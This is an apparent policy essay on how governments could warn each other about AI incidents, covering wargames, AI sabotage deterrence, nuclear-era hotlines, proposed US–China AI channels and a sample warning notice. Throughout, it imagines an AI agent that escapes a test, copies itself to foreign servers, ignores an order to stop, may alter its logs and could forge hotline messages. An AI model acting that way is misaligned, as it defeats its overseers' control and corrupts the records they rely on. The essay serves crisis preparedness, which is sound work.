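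Russia's own tracking appears to have ended the alarm. When Norway launched a similar rocket in January 1999, again after notifying Russia, Russian sensors detected it and confirmed that its path posed no threat. A military spokesman announced this as a routine matter. Defenders can't rule out an attack this way when they detect an AI agent, because its first hours in a network look much the same whether it escaped or someone sent it.

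### Wargames in which an AI-enabled weapon misfires

The Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, has run the best-documented exercises on an AI accident between the United States and China. The sessions ran from August 2023 to November 2024, according to the archive record, *AI GONE AWRY Game* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, 2024). *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 214 people in 48 teams. The participants had backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia, and played senior American officials advising the president.

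In the game's first move, Chinese militia boats are harassing an American carrier group near Taiwan, and the teams recommend rules for a new AI system that can aim and fire the ships' defences. The organisers told some teams that the system identified threats correctly 70–85% of the time and told others 95–99%. They also varied how well the crew had been trained. In the second move, the president has activated the system regardless of what the team advised, and it has fired on the militia boats and killed many Chinese fishermen.

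The teams then chose a response to one of two versions of China's behavior. In the calmer version, China condemns the shooting and announces exercises, but also calls for calm and pulls its boats back. In the more threatening one, it claims control of the sea and air around Taiwan, and American intelligence reports a secret speech in which Xi Jinping says the time is right for reunification.

China's behaviour significantly changed what the human teams chose, while the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. If a government receiving a warning thinks the same way, it will focus more on what country A's forces are doing than on a technical account of how the agent failed. The game can't show whether the teams responded to China's words or its actions, though, because in the calmer version China both spoke more softly and withdrew its boats.

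Teams were also fairly consistent. Among those that had made aggressive choices in the first move, 94% did so again after the misfire, compared with 65% of those that had started with restraint. These figures overstate how warlike the players were, because the scoring counted deterrence and even gathering intelligence as aggressive. They still suggest that an accident may do little to dissuade a government that has already settled on confrontation.

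Players in this study were on the side whose weapon misfired and knew it was an accident, so nobody had to decide whether to believe a warning. A later version of the game put players on the Chinese side, but again none of them had to make that decision. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes playing it in Washington in autumn 2025 with congressional staff and China specialists. The players acted as Chinese military leaders whose AI system fired on an American ship and killed some of its crew. American politicians called for retaliation, and intelligence reports indicated that the president was close to a formal alliance with Taiwan.

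Keating reports that every group had kept the system in a mode that required a human order to fire, but it misfired anyway because the script called for it. If China assured Washington in a real crisis that a human had to approve every shot, American officials would reasonably ask how this one could have been an accident. So although safeguards make accidents rarer, they also make a claim of accident harder to believe.

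One simulation, designed by a researcher named Payne, does include the missing uncertainty. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* quotes the design. Occasionally, chance replaces a player's chosen move with a more aggressive one, and only that player knows it was an accident. The opponent sees the move and has to guess the intention. The players are AI models, however, and there is good reason not to treat them as substitutes for officials. When Lamparth and colleagues had language models play the Hoover game, describing the simulated officials as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Those were older models, but no published Hoover result yet shows how people would handle the uncertainty in Payne's design.

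### Whether a warning invites sabotage

The fear that a warning will expose a dangerous lead comes from an argument about much more powerful systems than today's. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will disable a rival's project if it seems close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Other states have a reason to stop such a project whether or not the rival can control the system, because losing control would put everyone's survival at risk and keeping it could let the rival dominate everyone else.

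"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin by spying and then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training. If this failed, it could openly attack data centres or their power supply, first over the internet and then with missiles, and finally widen the conflict to other targets.

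On this view, a project can expect sabotage once even one rival thinks it poses an unacceptable risk. A government that reports losing control of its most advanced system gives its rivals evidence of such a risk. If country A expects sabotage in response to a warning, it has one more reason to stay silent.

Covert sabotage would also make it harder for governments to agree that an incident was an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of training are hard to predict even without interference, which gives a saboteur cover. If country A's agent goes wrong, its officials may suspect that country B tampered with it, and warning B would mean asking the main suspect for help. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that the threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace the sabotage. That may be true, but untraceable sabotage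 would leave both governments less able to trust a warning.

The argument applies much better to a system in training than to one that has already spread. A missile strike on country A's data centre would not remove the copies from servers in country B, and it might destroy the logs needed to find them. The danger of sabotage is greatest when the warning concerns an unreleased system that its developer is still improving. If the contractor's agent instead runs on a model that anyone can buy, country A should say so early, because the escape then reveals no secret lead.

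Some critics doubt that states could see enough to use the threat sensibly. AI Frontiers argues that they might mistake ordinary activity for a breakthrough, or miss a real one. A frightened government would then have to choose between waiting for better information and attacking before it was too late. A warning received at this point could calm country B by explaining strange activity at a data centre, or it could confirm what country B already feared.

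*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that deterrence needs red lines that states can monitor and communicate clearly. Governments don't share a definition of loss of control, so country A can't be sure whether warning others means admitting that it crossed one. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that red lines need not be precise, and that a small act of sabotage can itself show a rival that it has gone too far. Sabotage would be a bad way to communicate during an escape, because country A's engineers would see a new intrusion in the middle of their containment work and could easily mistake it for the agent's activity.

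*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers protect their projects well enough against hacking and covert sabotage, rivals will have only missiles left to threaten them with. A government that received an alarming warning would then have to choose between trusting the sender and starting a war.

Any estimate of how likely sabotage is remains a guess. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers China sabotaging an American project and multiplies three rough probabilities: 70% that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, 60% that it would then act, and 60% that the United States would back down. This gives about a 25% chance that such threats or attacks delay AI development by at least six months. Fear of escalation is one of the main reasons Delaney gives for thinking China might hold back. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage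 of AI probably won’t work*, is more doubtful. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a key assumption behind this kind of deterrence: that others can observe a project's progress and stop it before it produces a system smarter than people. A warning sent after control is lost may come too late for others to stop the project in time.

None of these estimates measures how a rival would react to an actual warning. The risk of sabotage is probably much lower for an ordinary agent like the contractor's. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose measures that would make a warning safer to send, including joint off-switches and data centre inspections. With a joint off-switch in place, country A could ask country B to help shut the project down, and country B would have less reason to attack it.

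## How hotlines between governments work and why they go unanswered

Once country A has decided to warn country B and has its list of servers ready, it still has to get the message to someone in country B who can act on it. This failed in 1995, when Norway's notice about its research rocket never reached the Russian radar crews. Governments set up hotlines to make delivering such messages routine.

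### The parts of a hotline

The best-known hotline is the Direct Communications Link, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slow ordinary diplomacy was. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, cites the Soviet ambassador's recollection that the embassy in Washington handed each message home to a telegraph messenger and hoped he wouldn't stop to chat on the way.

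The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (FAS, 1963) reserves the link for emergencies. Each government must keep its own end working and promptly deliver any message to its leader. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1987, work at a lower level, linking an office in the US State Department with one in the Russian defence ministry.

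| Part | Link of 1963 | Centers of 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends | Heads of government | Duty staff, for any agency with a notice to give |
| Who receives | Operators, who pass the message to the leader | Duty staff, who pass it to the agencies concerned |
| Form | Teleprinter text | Fax at first, encrypted e-mail from late 1995 |
| Language | Each side writes in its own | Each side writes in its own |
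| Proof of origin | Secret key tapes, exchanged through embassies | Secret keys on floppy disks, exchanged through embassies |
| Backup | A radio circuit beside the telegraph cable | Two separate satellite circuits |

According to *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016), the leaders' hotline went from teleprinters to fax machines in 1988 and to a secure e-mail system in 2008. Neither it nor the other link has ever been a red telephone. A written message leaves a record and gives the receiver time to translate it properly. A voice call allows quick questions, but a leader has to answer on the spot, through an interpreter.

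A hotline depends on its encryption keys as much as its cable. In 1963 the American and Soviet governments each prepared the tapes that the other would need to decode its messages, and gave them to the other's embassy in its own capital. If a message decoded into readable text, it had almost certainly come from someone with the matching tape. The hotline also needed its backup link because accidents broke the telegraph cable several times. A Danish bulldozer operator cut it near Copenhagen, and a Finnish farmer ploughed it up.

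The American center always has somebody ready to receive a message. The State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* describes three eight-hour shifts a day, each with an officer qualified in Russian. Notices follow agreed formats with standard wording, so nobody has to compose one from scratch and a computer can translate some of them. When an urgent notice arrives, the officers telephone the military and intelligence agencies before preparing the electronic version.

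Staff at the two centers also test the line by contacting each other every two hours, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023). Real traffic has included more than 25,000 notices under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, and American officials expected Russian notices to fall below a tenth of their 2019 level. *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* (Hammer, 2023) found that the daily contact continued anyway.

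The State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) excludes crisis management from the centers' role and leaves it to the leaders' hotline and ordinary diplomacy. But it lets either side send other messages through the centers as a sign of good will, and this clause has proved useful in an emergency.

### The 1971 promise to report nuclear accidents

A hotline does not oblige anyone to use it. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on some of the things they would have to tell each other. Their *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (State Department, 1971), known as the Accidents Measures Agreement, commits both sides in Article 1 to guarding against accidental or unauthorised use of their weapons. The next five articles deal with communication.

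| Article | What each government promises |
|---|---|
| 2 | To notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The weapon's owner must at once try to make it harmless or destroy it |
| 3 | To notify the other immediately if its missile warning system detects unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with that system or its communications, where this could create a risk of nuclear war between them |
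| 4 | To announce in advance any missile launch that will pass beyond its own territory in the other's direction |
| 5 | To act, in other unexplained nuclear incidents, so that the other is less likely to misread what it does. Either side may offer information or ask for it |
| 6 | To send urgent messages mainly over the leaders' hotline |

Article 2 is the closest precedent for a government admitting that its AI system has gone wrong. Most usefully, it covers "unexplained" incidents, so a government must give notice before it knows the cause. India, by contrast, could argue in 2022 that it had no finished investigation to share with Pakistan. The article covers unauthorised acts, so a government can't excuse its silence by blaming a disobedient officer. It also applies to weapons, which the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents leaves out.

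Under a similar rule, country A would have to tell country B about the agent on the first morning. The duty to make the weapon harmless would be harder to apply to an agent. The owner of a stray warhead has some chance of reaching it, but country A would have to explain in its notice how country B could disable the copies.

Articles 2 and 3 are weak because each government judges for itself whether an incident could lead to war. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet warning system wrongly reported five American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to raise the alarm further. Article 3 arguably called for a notice to Washington. No public account mentions one, and sending one would have shown the Americans that the Soviet system couldn't be trusted.

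Planned launches are much easier to report than accidents, because nobody has to admit a failure. The 1987 agreement moved launch notices to the new centers, where technicians exchange these routine messages many times a year. PNND's *Agreement on Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (1988) summarises a later deal that requires at least 24 hours' warning of every strategic missile launch. Accident notices, which are more embarrassing to send, stayed on the leaders' hotline and have to go through the leaders' offices.

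### The 2013 line for cyber incidents

In June 2013 the United States and Russia extended these arrangements to computer networks. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* lists links at three levels:

- the two countries' computer emergency teams exchange technical signs of malware that seems to come from the other's territory;
- the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers carry formal questions about incidents of national concern;
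- a secure voice line connects the White House cybersecurity coordinator with the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

This division would suit country A, which could send the server addresses to country B's technicians, send the official notice through the centers, and keep the voice line for when country B's leaders start to suspect an attack.

The Obama administration made the first known use of the arrangement on 31 October 2016, to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election rather than to report an accident. The message apparently went as text through the centers, and NBC Philadelphia reported that part of it invoked the law of armed conflict.

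The US Senate Intelligence Committee later counted eight messages in the exchange, four from each side, and found that only three had any substance. Washington followed its warning with technical details. Moscow denied any connection and said some of the same activity had also hit Russia. Susan Rice, then the national security adviser, told the committee that Russia had often complained that Washington didn't use the proper official channels, and that using this one would address that complaint.

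The line delivered the messages, and the other side replied without admitting anything. Using the line to make an accusation may also have made it less useful for its original purpose, which was to ask whether an intrusion was a mistake. Within two months, American officials had described the message to reporters. Country A would have to expect that a confidential admission might leak just as fast.

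### The US–China record

The United States and China agreed on a telephone link between their leaders in 1998 and on the Defense Telephone Link, between their defence ministries, in 2008. They added video to the defence link in 2015 and set up a separate line for cybercrime in 2016. During crises, American officials have usually been unable to reach their Chinese counterparts on these lines.

| When | What had happened | What happened to the calls |
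|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days |
| April 2001 | An American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island | Chinese officials didn't respond for 12 or 24 hours, depending on the account |
| March 2009 | Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship | The phone rang unanswered, and officials talked about a day later |
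| December 2016 | China's navy seized an American underwater drone | Neither side seems to have used the defence link |
| Autumn 2020 | Chinese commanders feared an American attack | General Mark Milley reached his counterpart and reassured him |
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan | The US defence secretary and Milley couldn't reach their counterparts |
| February 2023 | An American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister declined the call |

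Much of this record comes from *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). Sources disagree about what happened in 2001. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Karson and Koh) says that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered that year, while Pacific Forum (2022) says that nobody used the hotline and that other calls were not returned. If nobody used the hotline, the episode is evidence that officials avoided talking, but not that the hotline failed.

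A hotline can work in tests and still fail in a crisis. Within hours of the United States shooting down a Chinese balloon in 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry later said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). David Sedney, who negotiated the defence link for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders, and then nothing happened.

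During a crisis, either side may request a call on the defence link without the usual 48 hours' notice, and may offer a different official if the one requested is unavailable. The two defence ministries set out this exception in the Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015). People often blame the notice rule, and Karson and Koh cite it as a reason the link is too slow for AI incidents, but given the exception, it doesn't explain why Wei declined in 2023.

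Even so, the procedure is slow, and all of it is voluntary. The side that receives a request has 24 hours to accept or refuse in writing, and the call should preferably take place within 48 hours of the request. If the number of copies of country A's agent doubled every 12 hours, there would be four times as many after 24 hours, when the written answer is due, and 16 times as many after 48 hours.

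The one clear success came in 2020, when Beijing was the worried side. American officials had learned that China's military feared an "October surprise", an attack that President Trump might order shortly before the election. Milley, the top American military officer, reportedly promised his Chinese counterpart that he would call before any attack. Freeman and McFarland give part of the credit to unofficial contacts between the two countries, who had told the Pentagon about China's fears. Without them, Milley might not have known about those fears.

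### Why Beijing doesn't pick up

Chinese officials and scholars object to the idea behind the hotline as well as to particular calls. They think a reliable way to calm a crisis would encourage the United States to take more risks, such as flying surveillance planes closer to the Chinese coast. Freeman and McFarland compare this to a seatbelt that makes speeding feel safer to a driver. Agreeing on rules for encounters with these planes would also imply that the flights are legitimate, which China disputes.

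China Brief's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* quotes Wang Xue, a researcher at Nanjing University, who writes that China deliberately refuses and delays hotline calls to show resolve and put pressure on the other side. Some Chinese scholars add that the comparison with Moscow misleads Americans, because the Soviet Union was America's military equal, while China sees itself as weaker and so has more reason to keep secrets.

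China's chain of command would slow the answer in any case. Officials below the top leadership have little authority to talk, and one who spoke to a foreign government without approval could face accusations of foreign influence. The leaders first have to agree on a position, which can take days. Even a high-ranking official may lack authority. China Brief noted in 2024 that the defence minister, the American defence secretary's counterpart on the hotline, didn't sit on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

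The United States replies that the patrols will go on with or without a hotline, so a hotline only affects whether commanders can talk when two aircraft collide. Ely Ratner, then an assistant secretary of defense, told senators after the balloon incident that the lack of contact was "really dangerous". He also accused China of opening and closing channels to show pleasure or displeasure. Carnegie Endowment (2021) similarly argues that suspending contact after an incident removes the channel when both governments most need it.

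Neither side can prove its case from the record, because the United States patrolled near China both before and after the hotlines were set up. But the Chinese objection is much weaker for accidents with AI. Surveillance flights are deliberate, and a hotline makes them less risky for the side that orders them. Nobody wants an AI agent to escape, and a hotline does little to reduce the harm a country suffers by admitting that one has. The objection is stronger if country A runs hacking agents against country B on purpose, because country A could then hack more aggressively, knowing that it could call any discovered agent an accident.

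China does use some hotlines as intended. It has at least six along its disputed border with India, where battalion and brigade commanders can call each other at once after a scuffle. China and Russia also notify each other of missile launches. These exchanges concern narrow practical matters, and the commanders on the border with India can settle some of them themselves. An American warning consisting of server addresses and instructions for blocking them might fit this pattern better than a call between defence ministers.

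Text might also suit the Chinese system better. Freeman and McFarland take up Ruhl's suggestion of a text-only line on which the receiver can acknowledge a message without formally replying. A duty officer in Beijing could then confirm that the warning had arrived without committing anyone to anything. Even that would help country A, because a caller who gets no answer can't tell whether the other government is refusing to talk, still deliberating, or unaware of the call.

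China Brief more confidently interprets an unanswered call as a sign that Beijing sees no immediate danger of escalation, and an answered one as a sign that it does. The balloon and October surprise cases fit this interpretation. But an American president would be unwise to rely on it in an emergency, because leaders who were alarmed but still arguing among themselves would also not answer.

### What the public record can show

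Most messages on these lines are secret, so outsiders see an unrepresentative sample. The Pentagon had good reason to publicise the call that Wei refused, but a call that went well would usually stay private because both governments would want to use the line again. The published record probably makes the US–China lines look worse than they are, though many secret successes seem unlikely given what Sedney described.

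The US–Soviet hotline's effect on crises is hard to measure. Leaders used the 1963 link dozens of times, and an American defence secretary called it "invaluable in major crises". But they also had other ways to communicate, and nobody can know how those crises would have gone without it.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov use two episodes to argue for the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. In one, the United States raised the alert level of its forces after the attacks of 11 September 2001, while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. The State Department used its center to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". The message arrived, but Russia might have understood the alert without it, since the attacks were on television around the world and President Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President Bush that day.

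In the other episode, the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995, the notice got no further than the Russian foreign ministry. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that it would have reached the right people if it had gone through Russia's risk reduction center, which is part of the defence ministry. That is plausible because the notice would have started in the right ministry, though it would still have had to get from there to the radar station.

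Gottemoeller, a former under secretary of state for arms control, has more reason than most to think well of the centers, but she and Zhukov acknowledge a gap in the evidence and don't treat the number of messages as proof of safety. They suggest measuring how quickly staff translate a notice and get it to other agencies, and add that the effect on risk depends on who reads it and how they react. Governments could check the speed with drills. To check who reads a notice and how they react, they would need exercises in which the recipient has a reason not to answer.

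### Incidents that outrun the call

Even a hotline that works perfectly takes time. Officials have to agree on the wording and send it, and the receiver has to translate it and find someone who can decide what to do. Ruhl imagines an AI system, trained in a third country, that starts making money on the stock markets and probing critical infrastructure. Washington and Beijing might have only minutes to act together. No existing procedure between them is that fast.

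Governments can reduce the delay by authorising some warnings and responses in advance. Gottemoeller and Zhukov point out that the centers' notices are in effect pre-authorised, because the two governments settled the content when they agreed on the format. Country A could likewise let a duty officer send a standard warning as soon as the agent ignores an order to stop. Country B would have to authorise its own duty officer to block the listed servers, or the time saved in sending the warning would be lost waiting for approval to act on it. Several proposals would adapt these older arrangements to AI.

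The decision about retaliation shouldn't be made as quickly. A short, early message can give country B's leaders a reason to wait while their technicians check the server list. Fast and slow messages therefore need different people to send and receive them. Karson and Koh note that the existing US–China lines lack specialists who could judge how serious an AI incident is, so even a prompt answer might come from someone who couldn't use the information.

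A worse problem arises if the agent has got into the network that carries the warning. Encryption protects a message between the two terminals, but it doesn't help if the agent controls one of them. The agent could then read the warning, delay it or send a false one. A forged message is plausible after the falsified records and invented people of July 2026.

The American center has two spare sites and routes its messages to Russia by both satellite and undersea cable. These older backups protect it against a fire or a cut cable, but if every site runs the same software, one flaw could let an intruder into all of them. The 1987 agreement required identical fax machines at both ends, which ensured compatibility but would also have helped an intruder. Country A would do better with a second route that shares no software with the first. For example, an embassy official could simply deliver the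 same warning on paper, with a code agreed beforehand.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed a system called CATALINK that is meant to avoid these weaknesses. Leaders of several nuclear-armed states would exchange short text messages on small devices that do nothing else, which leaves an intruder less software to attack. The hardware and software would be open to inspection, so no government would have to trust equipment that another had built in secret. Messages would travel over a mesh network, in which each station can relay messages for the others by several means. They could still get through if the internet or much of the power supply failed.

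Such a system would be better than ordinary e-mail for warning about a spreading AI agent, as long as its devices stayed off networks the agent could reach. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest that outside experts, such as the system's developers, take part in briefings for the five recognised nuclear powers. Inspecting the published code helps only if someone competent does it, and an AI system that is good at finding software flaws could study the code too.

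## Proposed warning procedures for AI incidents

The existing communication lines between Washington and Beijing are slow, and few of the people who answer them could judge an AI incident. Researchers in both countries have therefore proposed procedures specifically for AI incidents. Most are confidence-building measures, which are often voluntary and lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons or technology. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classifies an AI incident channel as one of these measures because it would involve no inspections or penalties and require no changes to either country's AI programme.

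### The main designs

Ruhl proposed an AI hotline in 2024, which could be a new line or an agreement to discuss AI incidents over existing hotlines. An "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" would go with it, as the 1971 accidents agreement went with the nuclear hotline. Under the agreement, each country would tell the other about major AI training runs and new military systems that use AI. In one of Ruhl's scenarios, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants the Chinese military to know that whatever the drone does next is unintended.

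An older proposal, also for military machines, came from the US National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president until 2021. It suggested an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement", which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, later developed in a study that Ruhl's fund paid for. The model is the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships and to meet regularly to review incidents. Similar rules for drones could prevent some of the accidents that states can only explain afterwards over a hotline. The rules fit country A's agent badly, though, because ships may lawfully meet at sea, while the agent should not be in country B's networks at all.

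The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has published two designs for warning procedures. In the first, Karson and Koh describe a voluntary channel between civilian agencies, with three tiers that set when and how officials use it. They draw on a distinction from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading AI developers set up. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting and Incident Response* distinguishes between companies sharing information about flaws and threats at any time, reporting particular incidents to an authority, and responding to an incident by exchanging messages in real time with the people affected.

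In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. They adapt it from the talks in which the American and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea.

The most detailed Chinese proposal comes from Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) proposes first naming emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, then building them into a fuller crisis mechanism.

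| Design | Who runs it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ruhl's hotline and agreement | Open; the line serves civilian and military systems | Accidents, large training runs, new military systems |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Armed forces, if it follows the naval model | Autonomous military systems |
| Karson and Koh's channel | Civilian agencies | Malfunctions, loss of control, misuse and theft by non-state groups, but not clear attacks by a state |
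| Godek and Elmgren's dialogue | A coordinating group with civilian and military subgroups | AI risks and incidents, including reviews afterwards |
| Xiao's contact points | The agencies responsible for AI | Safety incidents, unexpected model behaviour, major cyber events, infrastructure failures, software flaws |

### Civilian or military hosts

Karson and Koh prefer civilian hosts because political rows disrupt military contacts more easily than civilian ones. In the United States, the State Department would lead because it already runs the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would supply the technical knowledge. In China, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator. The regulator could also lead. It has its own specialists and is close to the top leadership, so a notice could reach an engineer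 without first going up the political chain.

The argument for military hosts is that officers would be among the first to consider striking back. In 1995 the Russian foreign ministry did not pass on Norway's notice, and a civilian AI channel could fail in the same way. Godek and Elmgren therefore propose subgroups on both the military and civilian sides, and would leave military AI in the physical world, such as drones, to existing defence channels. The American nuclear center has a simpler safeguard, a serving senior officer as deputy director. Karson and Koh suggest giving the equivalent post in an AI center to someone from CAISI. Having both would be safer, because the CAISI deputy could read the notice and the officer could get it to the cyber command.

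The two governments also need to send people who can discuss the same issues. According to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), Washington sent technical experts to the 2024 AI talks in Geneva while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the talks drifted into trade complaints. Xiao describes a similar gap within each country, where companies and universities understand the most advanced models but only officials have the authority to manage a crisis.

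### Two countries or many

A channel between two countries is quicker to set up than a multilateral one, and no third government can delay a message. Karson and Koh add that the United States and China lead in the most advanced AI, so a line between them would cover most of the systems that matter.

But country A's agent is on servers in several countries, and most of them would be left out of a channel between A and B. Some Chinese scholars also object to a two-country channel on principle. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports Cai Cuihong of Fudan University's argument that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. In the same survey, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wants Britain, France and Russia to join the understanding Washington and Beijing reached in 2024 that humans must control nuclear weapons.

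Karson and Koh would design a two-country channel so that other countries could join later. It would help if the two governments used a message format from the start that others could read, because countries that never join the channel could then adopt the format too.

### Voluntary or binding

Voluntary arrangements are easier to agree on because neither government gives anything up, but they are also easy to abandon. In 2023, for example, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Even so, War on the Rocks adds, a government that suddenly stops sending its usual notices gives others an early sign of trouble.

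A binding duty to warn makes a government's silence more suspicious, even when it hasn't noticed its accident. Governments also might not comply with the duty. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer discusses how China might behave after a major AI security incident. China's handling of COVID-19 suggests that it would withhold information about what had happened.

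Several Chinese experts nonetheless want definite rules. Sun wants the two governments to name the responsible departments and agree on which incidents require a notice, and Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel also at Tsinghua, wants clear conditions for making contact, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026).

Any warning rules should depend on facts that both sides can observe. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent" of helping their own companies. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A better condition is that the agent kept running after an order to stop, though at first only the country sending the warning can see whether that happened.

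The two governments could also agree to obligations that apply only to the receiver, such as acknowledging every message within an hour.

### Accidents only, or attacks as well

Karson and Koh would not let states use the channel for clearly hostile incidents that investigators have traced to a state, for arguments about attribution, or for exchanging intelligence. States soon stop admitting mistakes over a channel full of accusations like those Washington sent Moscow in 2016.

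Other proposals go further. According to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), Fred Teng, head of the America China Public Affairs Institute, wants an emergency channel for AI-enabled attacks on critical systems. The industry analyst Paul Triolo has suggested a crisis mechanism with red lines for cyber operations and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is more than the talks can achieve for now.

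On the first morning, country B can see only an intruder, so it cannot tell which class the incident belongs to. Karson and Koh exclude only *clear* attacks by a state, so country B could still use the line to ask about an unexplained intrusion. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche worries about this situation. If AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, he says, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no attack was under way.

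However, the ban on attribution needs an exception, because the most useful message country A can send is "this agent is ours and nobody ordered it into your networks", which is an attribution. A workable rule would let a government attribute an incident to itself but not to the other government.

The channel's threshold could also delay a warning. Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a sudden event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have met that definition, and country A's agent might not meet it until its copies had done serious damage. Early warnings would therefore have to go through the channel's lower tiers.

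### Routine use or emergencies only

In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy recommend that the US and Chinese governments get used to talking before a crisis. Karson and Koh also want regular exchanges outside emergencies. Staff who trade messages every week learn each other's vocabulary and notice quickly when the equipment breaks.

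Routine contact isn't enough. Chinese officers answered test calls on the defence link but then declined an important call. Routine contact also gives governments more exchanges to suspend. Beijing suspended several military, law enforcement and climate dialogues after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. An urgent notice can also be missed on a busy line unless the two sides mark and route it differently from routine messages.

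The subject of routine messages probably matters more than their frequency. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked two groups of experts to rate 12 possible topics for AI talks by value and by the chance of progress. One group had taken part in official US–China dialogues and the other in unofficial talks on AI safety. The first group gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. Xiao also lists notices about AI vulnerabilities among the things the two governments could exchange. Such notices would make good routine messages because they contain the same sort of technical detail as a warning about an escaped agent, help both countries, and require no apology from the sender.

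### What a first message could look like

The draft below illustrates a warning that country A sends to country B at 06:30 UTC, about eight hours after the agent escapes and before anyone understands the cause.

| Field | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Status | Urgent. First notice. We will correct it as we learn more. |
| Time and event | At about 22:40 UTC on 3 May, an AI agent left the networks that our government had asked a contractor to test. It rented servers abroad and copied itself to them. Nobody ordered it into networks in your country. At 05:10 UTC on 4 May the contractor ordered it to stop. The copies abroad are still running. |
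| Systems affected | Eleven rented servers, four of them in your country. The agent's logs show connections to two companies and one ministry in your country. The annex names them. |
| Indicators you can check | The annex lists the servers' addresses, the accounts that paid for them, the times of 38 logins and a digital fingerprint of the agent's main file. We are confident of the addresses. We are less sure of the times, because the agent may have altered its logs. |
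| What we do not know | Whether there are more copies, whether the agent took any data, and why it left the test. |
| Steps taken | The contractor has shut down its own machines. We have asked the hosting companies to suspend the accounts. |
| Help requested | Please disconnect the four servers and keep their disks. Block the listed addresses, and tell us about any server that is not on the list. Please confirm that you have received this message. |
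| Next update | 09:30 UTC, even if we have nothing new. Our duty officer can take questions before then. |

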